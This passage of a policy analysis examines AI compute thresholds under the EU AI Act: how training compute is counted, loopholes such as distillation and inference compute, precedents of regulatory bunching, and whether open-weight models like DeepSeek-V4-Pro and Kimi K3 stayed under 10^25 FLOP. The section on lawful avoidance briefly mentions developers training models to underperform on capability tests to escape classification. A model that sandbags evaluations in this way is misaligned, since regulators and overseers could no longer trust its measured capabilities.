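The developer needs a penalty to open the model, even though opening it benefits the developer, because the companies bargain before the developer sets the level of openness. With a 97% share and no penalty, the formulas give the developer about 0.09 if it stays closed and 0.058 if it opens the model. The fine-tuner would never agree to that share, knowing that the developer would stay closed. The penalty reduces the payoff from staying closed to about 0.04. The fine-tuner can then accept a smaller share of closed revenue, confident that the developer will open the model.

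In the second outcome, regulation transfers money from the developer to the fine-tuner. With a stronger base model (α0 = 1, h = 0.01, ε = 0.1), each company gets about 0.49 without regulation, and the model stays almost closed. A higher θ, backed by a sufficient penalty, makes the model more open and leads to more fine-tuning. Opening this model costs the developer ten times as much as opening the weak one, yet in both cases the fine-tuner can add at most 0.5 to the model's performance.

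In the last outcome, the openness threshold θ is too demanding relative to the penalty p, so the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed. Both companies are worse off, and the model is no more open. If θ and p are both too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

For the EU, the game is most relevant below 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the open-source waivers end, so p is effectively zero and the game generally predicts that strong models will stay closed. Kimi K3, a strong model with published weights, does not fit this prediction well. One likely reason is competition among developers, which the game omits because it includes only one developer.

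The game also leaves out safety harms, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Both companies can gain in the game even if the fine-tuned model would help someone attack a hospital. The results can help a regulator predict whether a reward for openness will work, but they can't show whether more openness is desirable or where to set a compute threshold.

### French employers

Many French labour rules start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report its employment contracts monthly. Making ten or more people redundant at once also becomes more expensive.

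Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these rules from the sizes companies chose. They used French tax records for 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. In most countries, the number of companies falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged at around 46 to 49 employees and dropped sharply at 50. About 12% of companies with 49 employees still had exactly 49 the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

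The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the data and estimated the extra costs needed to explain the bulge, the gap and the smaller number of companies beyond it. They found that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labour, although other assumptions about how efficiently companies expand gave figures from 0.7% to 5.9%. A company that would have had up to about 59 employees was better off stopping at 49. At that size the rules cost roughly €14,000 a year, so a fairly small expense was enough to make companies noticeably smaller.

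Later work suggests that much of the bulge came from firms under-reporting their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared the headcounts employers declared for tax with headcounts reconstructed from workers' social security records. The peak at 49 appeared only in the declared numbers. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, from the French research institute IPP, explains that the legal headcount is difficult to calculate and not public. Compliance with some rules therefore depends in practice on what the employer declares, so employers appear to risk little by lying.

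Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain their results, because employers risked heavy fines and prison. They also found a less clear drop at 50 employees in a second set of records with data on individual workers. Still, the new evidence weakens their estimates, since a company that only pretends to have 49 employees hasn't given up any output.

Developers could appear to stay below a compute threshold by underreporting, because they calculate their own training compute and outside estimates are rough. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 but declared 9 × 10^24, an outsider would struggle to prove the discrepancy without the processor logs. A cluster of declared figures just below the threshold would therefore not show that developers had trained smaller models.

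The French case also shows why the first crossing may be the most expensive. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the rule as a one-off cost when a company first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax for as long as it stays at or above that size. An AI developer likewise has to write its first safety framework and find evaluators, but can reuse much of that work for the next model. If K falls from $5 million to $1 million after the first crossing, the limit in the cost model falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the threshold, so the rules would hold back newcomers more than established laboratories.

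### American banks

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 tightened US bank regulation after the financial crisis. Banks with over $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit-card fees and report to a new consumer regulator. Those above $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for their own failure.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, studied about 40,000 quarterly bank records from 2001 to 2019. After a 2010 law imposed new duties on banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, more banks than expected were just below those thresholds. The pattern was absent before the law and did not appear at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain it.

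From the size of the bulges, the researchers estimated that crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profits, and crossing $50 billion a further 0.11%. A bank that would otherwise have held about $11 billion would do equally well by shrinking to $10 billion or complying. At the average profit rate in the data, shrinking would mean giving up $1 billion in assets to avoid costs of about $0.7 million a year. The last billion dollars of assets added very little profit, which is the same effect as in the AI cost model.

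After Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion, though this rests on only one year of data. This response is good evidence that the rules had caused the bunching.

The banks' behaviour also implied lower costs than the banks reported in surveys. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the law cost at most 0.52% of profits, while one survey put the cost at 1.8% and another at 9.9%. Companies may exaggerate when they hope for lighter rules, so regulators should treat AI developers' own figures for K with some caution.

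### How far the comparison holds for AI

These precedents make it plausible that some AI developers will stop short of a threshold, but the effect may be much larger or smaller. France has hundreds of thousands of manufacturing records, so bunching below a threshold is easy to see there. In 2025, Epoch counted only 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, most with imprecise compute estimates. With so few models, even strong bunching could look like chance.

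French employers and American banks have to stay below their thresholds year after year to avoid the extra rules, while a developer decides separately for each model. It can release several models below 10^25 FLOP, then cross the threshold with its next flagship. It can also stop a training run early much more easily than a company can dismiss staff, which should make bunching just below the threshold more common.

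An AI developer could also lose much more by crossing a threshold than French employers and American banks did. Those firms paid moderate costs to carry on with ordinary business, but a law that barred an open release could remove the main reason for training the model.

### Do developers want to use less compute anyway?

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute is an especially poor basis for a threshold. Companies generally want to grow, he wrote, so staying below an asset threshold like those in Dodd–Frank at least means giving up something they want. But compute is a cost they already want to reduce, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to find cheaper methods. Once they do, the threshold no longer covers the models lawmakers had in mind.

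His main evidence in Hyperdimensional is how quickly efficiency was improving. He cited an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. This comparison uses model size, not training compute, so it supports his argument only indirectly. He also cited Sakana AI, a Japanese company that combined existing open models into a better one with very little new compute.

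The contrast between size and cost is weaker than it first appears, because employees are also a cost. French companies would presumably be happy to produce the same goods with fewer workers, but they hire because workers help them earn more, just as developers buy compute to earn more. The threshold at 50 employees still seems to influence some of these companies.

A developer that finds a more efficient method can use it to train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. In the cost model, suppose a new method makes every operation worth g of the old ones. Profit becomes

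b ln(gC) − cC = b ln g + b ln C − cC

The extra term, b ln g, doesn't depend on C, so the preferred run is still b/c. The developer uses just as much compute as before and gets a more capable model. Its loss from stopping at the threshold doesn't change either.

The largest training runs have followed this pattern. Epoch's compute estimate for Grok-3 in 2025 is about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4 in 2023, even though methods improved in between. Ball recognised that leading developers want enormous scale but gave more weight to their interest in efficiency, whereas at the frontier the interest in scale has clearly been stronger.

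His argument works better for a developer that needs only a certain level of capability, such as a company building a model to answer customers' questions. Suppose the compute needed for that level falls by a factor of three each year. If training the model today would take 1.9 times the threshold compute, the developer could train an equally good one below the threshold about seven months from now. It may then lose less by waiting than by complying or accepting a weaker model.

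A threshold gives a developer an extra reason to use less compute mainly when the saving would bring it below the threshold. A laboratory planning a training run at ten times the threshold would have the same duties if it halved its compute, and one far below the threshold has none of those duties either way, although both still want lower computing bills.

Ball's stronger argument, which Hooker also made, is that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Headcount thresholds are less affected, since a 50-person company in France can do roughly the same work from one year to the next. Ball would accept compute-based reporting for frontier models but not broader duties.

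Ordinary cost-cutting also makes avoidance hard to recognise. A developer that stops training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have wanted to stay below the AI Act's threshold, or it may have run out of money or reached the quality it wanted. The compute figure alone can't distinguish these cases, so showing avoidance requires other evidence, such as planning documents or a shift in behaviour after the rules change.

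## What counts towards the compute total?

In the EU, a developer must count nearly all the compute that makes its model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of another model whose outputs its own model learned from. Another firm that trains the published weights further normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. These rules work fairly well when one developer does all the training, but they leave gaps when open models build on one another.

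### Two ways to calculate the total

The European Commission lets developers choose their method. With the hardware-based method, a developer multiplies four numbers:

training compute = processors × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the processors' peak speed that the run achieves on average. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 NVIDIA H100 processors for 30 days at 40% utilisation. With the peak speed that the Commission uses for this chip, the total is

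10,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

At 38% utilisation, the same run comes to 9.7 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, and typically doubles when each number takes half as many bits. A developer that uses the peak speed for the wrong format could miscalculate the total by a factor of two.

With the architecture-based method, a developer multiplies the number of operations the model performs for each piece of training data by the amount of data. For dense language models, this reduces to the 6 × N × D formula used earlier. The formula ignores some operations that increase with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues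 (2025) used a more detailed method and calculated 4.06 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% more than the simple formula gives.

The two methods don't always agree this closely. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both results and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission instead accepts a single estimate by any method, if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30%.

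A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 may therefore have a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The margin allows for uncertainty, but developers cannot subtract it from their estimates, so one whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 must still notify the Commission. Because of the margin, even a complete set of honest declarations would show only roughly whether totals bunch below the threshold.

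### What the developer must include

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table compares its guidelines with the JRC study, which treats some of the same cases differently.

| Computation | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other developers could reuse the data |
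| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Exploratory runs that only teach the staff something | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out, but count running the teacher in some cases |
| Training a separate reward model | Leave out | Leave out, unless the two models train each other |
| Training weights that the new model reuses | Count | Count only the largest model in some cases |
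| Evaluations and red-teaming | Leave out | Leave out |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. If it abandons the experiment and uses none of the data, it doesn't count any of that computation.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. The compute used to update the weights clearly counts. The guidelines don't specify whether the compute used to generate the attempts counts too, but the attempts are private data generated for training, so the rule on synthetic data seems to cover them. They can account for most of the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned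 the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the play would miss more than 99% of the computation.

How reused weights are counted can also change the total by a large factor. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would apparently add up the compute for all ten, giving 10^26. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest, giving 10^25, because combining models doesn't add their abilities together. They acknowledge that developers could use this approach to hide compute, though they had no evidence of anyone doing so.

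For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the weights. A developer can therefore leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data when checking whether its model has passed 10^23 FLOP, but must include it when checking the 10^25 threshold.

### How a regulator could check the figure

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates and investigating large differences. Cloud companies' records could provide another check, though according to the study, the AI Act may not give regulators the legal authority to demand them. To find undeclared training runs, regulators could keep a register of big computing clusters, protect whistleblowers and require cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Splitting a run across several sites makes it harder to observe but doesn't reduce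 the total the developer must count.

Some of these checks are easier for open-weight models. Anyone can work out from the published architecture how many parameters the model uses for each token, so the main figure to take on trust is the number of training tokens. Anyone can also test whether the model performs unusually well for its declared compute, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a reason to investigate. This would be a weak basis for an accusation of underreporting, though, because efficient training also produces a strong model with a low declared total. GLM-5.2 might look suspicious on such a test even if Z.ai had counted everything correctly.

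### When another firm modifies the model

The European Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, it presumes such an effect when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

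Suppose a developer has published an open-source model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and someone trains it with another 3 × 10^24. If the original developer does the extra training, the total is

8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including after release, as development of the same model. The provider must therefore notify the Commission, loses the open-source waivers and takes on the systemic-risk duties. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf, including training, counts as the provider's own.

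The developer might object that this model was already public, and that Recital 111 of the Act describes the total as covering work done "prior to deployment". The Commission would probably reject that argument, because under the guidelines providers should monitor the total throughout the model's life.

The result is less clear if an unrelated firm does the extra training. The firm has used 3 × 10^24, or 37.5% of the original compute. This is more than a third (about 2.7 × 10^24), so the firm becomes the provider of the modified model. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification. It can also use the waivers if it releases the modified model as open source and the model has no systemic risk.

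Whether the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk depends on which part of the guidelines applies. Under the section on modifications, the presumption applies when the original model already had systemic risk, which this one didn't. But an annex requires developers that build on existing weights to include the compute used to train those weights, which again brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

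The annex seems the better guide, because the Act's presumption covers any general-purpose model above the threshold and makes no exception for modified ones. The firm could reply that the Commission's section on when modifiers take on systemic-risk duties doesn't include this case, but a cautious firm would notify the Commission anyway.

The table adds a third case, in which the unrelated firm uses slightly less compute.

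| Who trains the model further | Extra compute | Provider of the result | Systemic-risk duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original developer | 3 × 10^24 | Original developer | Yes, unless it successfully contests the label |
| Another firm | 3 × 10^24 (37.5%) | The other firm | Probably, but the wording is unclear |
| Another firm | 2.5 × 10^24 (31%) | Normally no new provider | Nobody clearly owes them |

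The extra 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training brings the model's total to 1.05 × 10^25, but the firm that modified it is below the one-third mark and the original developer had no part in the extra training. The Commission could still treat the firm as a provider if the modification changed the model significantly enough. The guidelines don't specify whether to add up the compute from a series of modifications by different firms when each is below one third.

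### If nobody knows the original compute

A firm that modifies an open model may not know how much compute went into it. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission replaces the one-third mark with a fixed amount:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of 10^25;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise, which is a third of 10^23.

In the example, if the firm did not know the original total, the threshold would fall from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of about 80. Firms that plan large modifications therefore have a reason to choose models whose developers publish their parameter and token counts. Without a public list of models with systemic risk, a firm might not know which of the two fallback amounts applies, and they differ by a factor of 100.

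### Techniques that save training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates the effects of the four techniques mentioned earlier for gaining capability without crossing a compute threshold. The paper dates from January 2025, six months before the Commission's guidelines. Its estimates are early and come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

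| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule | Commission guidelines of July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Clear general improvement at about 14.4% extra compute | Count it above 15% of the original compute | The provider's own fine-tuning counts; the one-third rule covers other firms |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about 10 times the compute | Allow for the saving when applying a threshold | The teacher's training doesn't count |
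| Expanding a smaller trained model | Saves 20–76% of the compute | Allow for the saving when applying a threshold | Training of the reused weights counts |
| Using more compute to run the model | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 99% of training compute | Take running compute into account | Doesn't count unless it generates private training data |

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what amounts to training a new model. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a clear general improvement. In data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling laws, a model's prediction error varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% reduction. The scaling law then gives

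0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. They designed this rule for Executive Order 14110, whose text didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. It would include the 2.5 × 10^24 addition in the example above, because 31% is well over the limit.

More recent evidence suggests that 15% would no longer single out unusual cases. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for R1, its reasoning model, on work after pre-training. They also describe a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after additional training that used about 2% of the original compute. Fine-tuning can therefore produce large gains in one subject long before it reaches 15%, although a single mathematics test is weak evidence of general ability.

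Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Estimates of how much compute this saves vary widely. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another model, MiniMA, used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. If regulators assumed a tenfold saving for every student, they would treat a distilled model at 10^24 FLOP as if it had used 10^25. That would be too strict for the models in the first experiment. The examples also mostly involve small, older models.

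Model expansion adds parameters to a trained model and continues training. A saving of 20% to 76% means the larger model performs like one trained from scratch with 1.25 to 4.2 times as much compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds the compute used to train the smaller model to the larger model's total. The total still excludes the compute saved, but this rule removes most of the advantage of starting from a model just below the threshold.

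### Compute spent on running a model

After training, a model can use extra compute by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that for mathematics and programming, running a model with 100,000 to a million times the usual compute could replace training it with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. This is expensive for a model with millions of users, but it may be affordable for a few valuable tasks.

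The September 2026 paper *Beyond Training* found no existing duties on this kind of compute, but it compared only the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and a voluntary British code. The American state laws and Chinese proposals described earlier also base their compute thresholds on training. The Commission could still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if extra running compute gave it the capabilities of a frontier model.

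This gap is hard to close for open-weight models, because the developer can't measure use on other people's machines. A rule that added up all use would also penalise popularity, since a weak model with many users could have a higher compute total than a powerful model with few. A limit on the compute spent on each task would track capability better, but the developer of an open model couldn't enforce it after publishing the weights.

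### Capability inherited from public models

Open weights let a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. The original compute should count towards the developer's total if it copies the weights and continues training, but most of that compute is not counted if it trains a new model on the public model's outputs.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B as a teacher and generates a trillion tokens of text. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes

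2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on that text. Under the European Commission guidelines, the student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the text is private and 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it is publicly available. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the teacher model doesn't count in either case.

Leaving out the teacher's training makes sense because thousands of students could learn from the same teacher, and adding its full compute to each would put even tiny models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues also found no reliable way to work out what share of a teacher's compute contributes to the student's ability. The Commission also leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public text.

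Closed models can be teachers too, and their use can be even harder to measure, because the student's developer can't see how much compute the API provider used to answer its requests. A developer that runs an open teacher on its own hardware can at least count the operations. But anyone can use an open teacher without its developer knowing, so a regulator can't get a list of students from the teacher's developer. As public models improve, a declared total will be a worse guide to what a new model can do.

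### Lawful avoidance and breach

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of the AI Act but works against its purpose and saves the firm money. Its examples are mostly hypothetical, because it found little documentation of firms doing this under the Act. The examples include training smaller models and distilling a model below the threshold from a larger one. Both are lawful if the developer counts all the compute the Act requires, and a developer may choose a smaller training run to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold.

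A developer breaches the Act if its model exceeds the threshold and it fails to notify the Commission. Leaving out the compute used to generate private synthetic data to stay below 10^25 FLOP would probably be a breach too. The guidelines aren't binding, so a developer could defend a different way of counting in court, but it would struggle to defend this omission because Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation. An honest estimate that turns out slightly low is different from a deliberate omission, which is one reason the Commission expects developers to document their assumptions.

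The open-source waivers raise a similar question. Yew and colleagues describe "open-washing", in which a firm claims the benefits of openness while withholding documentation, restricting the licence or publishing a model that few people can afford to run. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after the paper, make part of this easier to judge. A developer whose licence disqualifies it from the waivers breaches the Act if it skips the required paperwork. Publishing a model that needs very expensive hardware is still lawful.

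Firms may also try to get their products into a less demanding legal category. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could present a product for schools as a general-purpose model, because the Act places stricter requirements on AI systems designed for education. They also expect some developers to choose tests on which their models do badly, or to train models to underperform, so that the models don't appear to have high-impact capabilities.

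They include these testing tactics among practices that may be technically lawful, but that is doubtful once a developer submits the results to the Commission to contest a systemic-risk classification. The developer is supposed to provide the information it has about the model's capabilities, and the Commission can reverse a favourable decision if that information proves substantially incomplete or misleading.

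## Have developers of open models stayed below the thresholds?

Most large open-weight models released since late 2024 appear to be below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but there is little sign that their developers deliberately stayed under it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes out at about 97% of the threshold, which could reflect an attempt to avoid the rules or ordinary commercial decisions. Kimi K3 has probably crossed the threshold. Meta, a prominent critic of the EU's rules, has excluded Europe from the licences of models well below the threshold, but has also published a model at almost four times the threshold.

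### What avoidance would look like

If developers were avoiding the threshold, unusually many models should fall just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it, and this pattern should appear only after developers knew about the rule. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, it entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so the first models shaped by the rule would probably have come out in the second half of 2024.

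A developer's own explanation would be better evidence than any of these patterns. An internal plan that capped a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because of the AI Act would show that the developer deliberately kept that model below the threshold. The lack of such an explanation is much weaker evidence that regulation played no part, since a company that reduced a run to avoid regulation has little reason to disclose it.

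### How many tokens it takes to cross

Rearranging the 6 × N × D formula gives the number of training tokens at which a model reaches the EU threshold:

tokens at the threshold = 10^25 ÷ (6 × active parameters)

A dense model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10^25 training operations after about 4 trillion tokens, and a sparse model with 49 billion active parameters does so after about 34 trillion. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 takes ten times as many tokens.

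The table applies the calculation to 15 open-weight releases. Most of the 2024 estimates come from Epoch AI, and those for DBRX and Grok-1 use the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, a public list of flagship open-weight models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives K3's active parameter count. Developers' own reports, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), supply most of the other recent figures. A dash means there is no confirmed figure, but this doesn't imply that the developer refused to publish one.

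| Model | Year | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Tokens to reach 10^25 (trillion) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-1 | 2024 | 79 | Undisclosed | – | 21 | *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* |
| DBRX | 2024 | 36 | 12 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 46 | *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340 | 9 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4.9 | Epoch AI |
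| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 | Meta's report |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 123 | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | 14 | Epoch AI, partly from test scores |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 72.7 | 18 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 23 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 | DeepSeek's V3 report |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 | *Kimi K2* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 5.1 | – | At most 7.5 × 10^24 | 327 | OpenAI's processor-hours |
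| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 | 17 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 128 | *UberWeb* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 128 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 40 | At least 28.5 | At least 6.8 × 10^24 | 42 | GLM-5's main run |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 104 | – | – | 16 | *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 2026 | 23.6 | – | – | 71 | *K2-Horizon* |

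Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million NVIDIA H100 processor-hours, according to OpenAI's model card. Even at the chip's full 16-bit speed, that would be 7.5 × 10^24 operations, and training usually runs well below full speed. The table leaves out Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4 because any estimate would be a guess without confirmed parameter and token counts.

The last numerical column explains most of what has happened since 2024. Developers now commonly train on 15 to 33 trillion tokens, so a model crosses the EU threshold only if it has more than about 50 to 110 billion active parameters. Dense models as large as Llama 3.1 405B cross it early in training. Most sparse models stay well below it, regardless of whether their developers considered the AI Act.

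The three models with estimates above the threshold all came out in June and July 2024, just before the Act took effect, and no later model in the table has a confirmed total above it. We would expect this pattern if developers were avoiding the threshold, but the industry's move from dense to sparse models at the same time could also explain it. DeepSeek-V3, which made sparse models famous, came out that December. The dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

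### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, just below the threshold

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most suspicious case in the table. Its main training run works out as

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on another trillion tokens would have brought the model almost exactly to the threshold. A developer that wanted the largest training run it could lawfully do without taking on the extra duties might have stopped at the same point.

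The coincidence is less striking in light of V4-Flash, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained at around the same time. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so DeepSeek could have trained it on 128 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. DeepSeek stopped at 32 trillion, close to the 33 trillion it used for V4-Pro. Something other than the AI Act must have determined how long V4-Flash trained, most likely the supply of good data or the budget, and the same reason could explain how long V4-Pro trained. It can't explain why V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, though, and DeepSeek could have chosen that number with the threshold in mind.

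V4-Pro may in fact exceed the threshold, because the formula covers only the main run and later training also counts. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the main run, would take it over. DeepSeek did a lot of training after the main run. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialist models for tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

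If all of that counted, V4-Pro would almost certainly be above 10^25. DeepSeek reportedly spent about 20% of its compute budget on this kind of work for its earlier reasoning model, R1. But the Commission lets developers leave out the training of teacher models, and DeepSeek could argue that its specialists were teachers. In that case, mainly the final stage counts. There, the combined model generates answers, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then learns from them, at about six more. At that rate, it would take

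(3 × 10^23) ÷ (8 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^11 tokens

or about 770 billion tokens of generated answers, to reach the threshold. That is a lot for a finishing stage, so V4-Pro could lawfully be on either side of the line depending on how DeepSeek classifies its specialists. A developer trying hard to avoid the threshold would probably have left itself a larger margin.

### Kimi K3 has probably crossed

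Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but the number of tokens it was trained on is unconfirmed. If Moonshot used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as for Kimi K2, the main training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V4-Pro. The total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP with GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens and 2.1 × 10^25 with V4-Pro's 33 trillion. To stay below the threshold, Moonshot would have had to use about as much data as it did for K2, a model a year older, and even then later training might have taken K3 over.

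Moonshot also says it wanted to scale up. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports the company's argument that open developers have made rapid progress with reasoning and reinforcement learning but have hardly increased the size of their initial training runs, and that most open models have stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot thought this would make open models increasingly similar while the best closed models pulled ahead. A company trying to stay under a compute threshold would be unlikely to make that argument in public.

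K3's later training also seems to have been extensive. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated computing environments to train and evaluate the model, many of them for reinforcement learning. It also trained nine teacher models and distilled them into one, so the rule on teachers is also relevant to K3.

The developer of a model above the threshold must meet the EU's full set of duties, but it may not expect anyone to enforce them. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary published soon after the launch, presumes that Moonshot won't comply with EU or Californian rules in practice and that neither authority will act for now. This is only an opinion, but if Moonshot also expects no enforcement, it has no reason to avoid the threshold. The same may be true of other developers with little business in Europe.

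### Other reasons for low compute

Many Chinese laboratories have fewer chips than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites technical commentary that attributes R1's low cost partly to engineering under US export controls. Those controls may therefore have kept more Chinese models below the EU threshold than the EU's rules have.

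The clearest statement of a budget comes from South Korea. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters, which its developer built for the government's "sovereign AI" programme. The developer had 512 NVIDIA B200 processors for about 70 days. It worked out how many operations they could perform in that time, treated the result as fixed and designed the model to fit. At 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak speed, the total is

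512 × (6.05 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.40 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. Either figure is well below the threshold, and the developer's explanation accounts for it without any mention of regulation.

A chip shortage doesn't fully determine the size of a final training run, because developers also use compute to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI has compared MiniMax's and Z.ai's reported compute spending with the cost of training the models they released soon afterwards. Comparisons like this could show that a developer had enough compute to cross the threshold by moving some from other work, but not why it chose not to.

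The cost of running a model also pushes training compute down. Each active parameter adds computation for every token, in both training and use, so a developer that wants to offer a cheap service will choose fewer active parameters. DeepSeek presents V4 mainly as a way to make very long inputs affordable. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory to store earlier text. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* also treats this saving as V4's key innovation.

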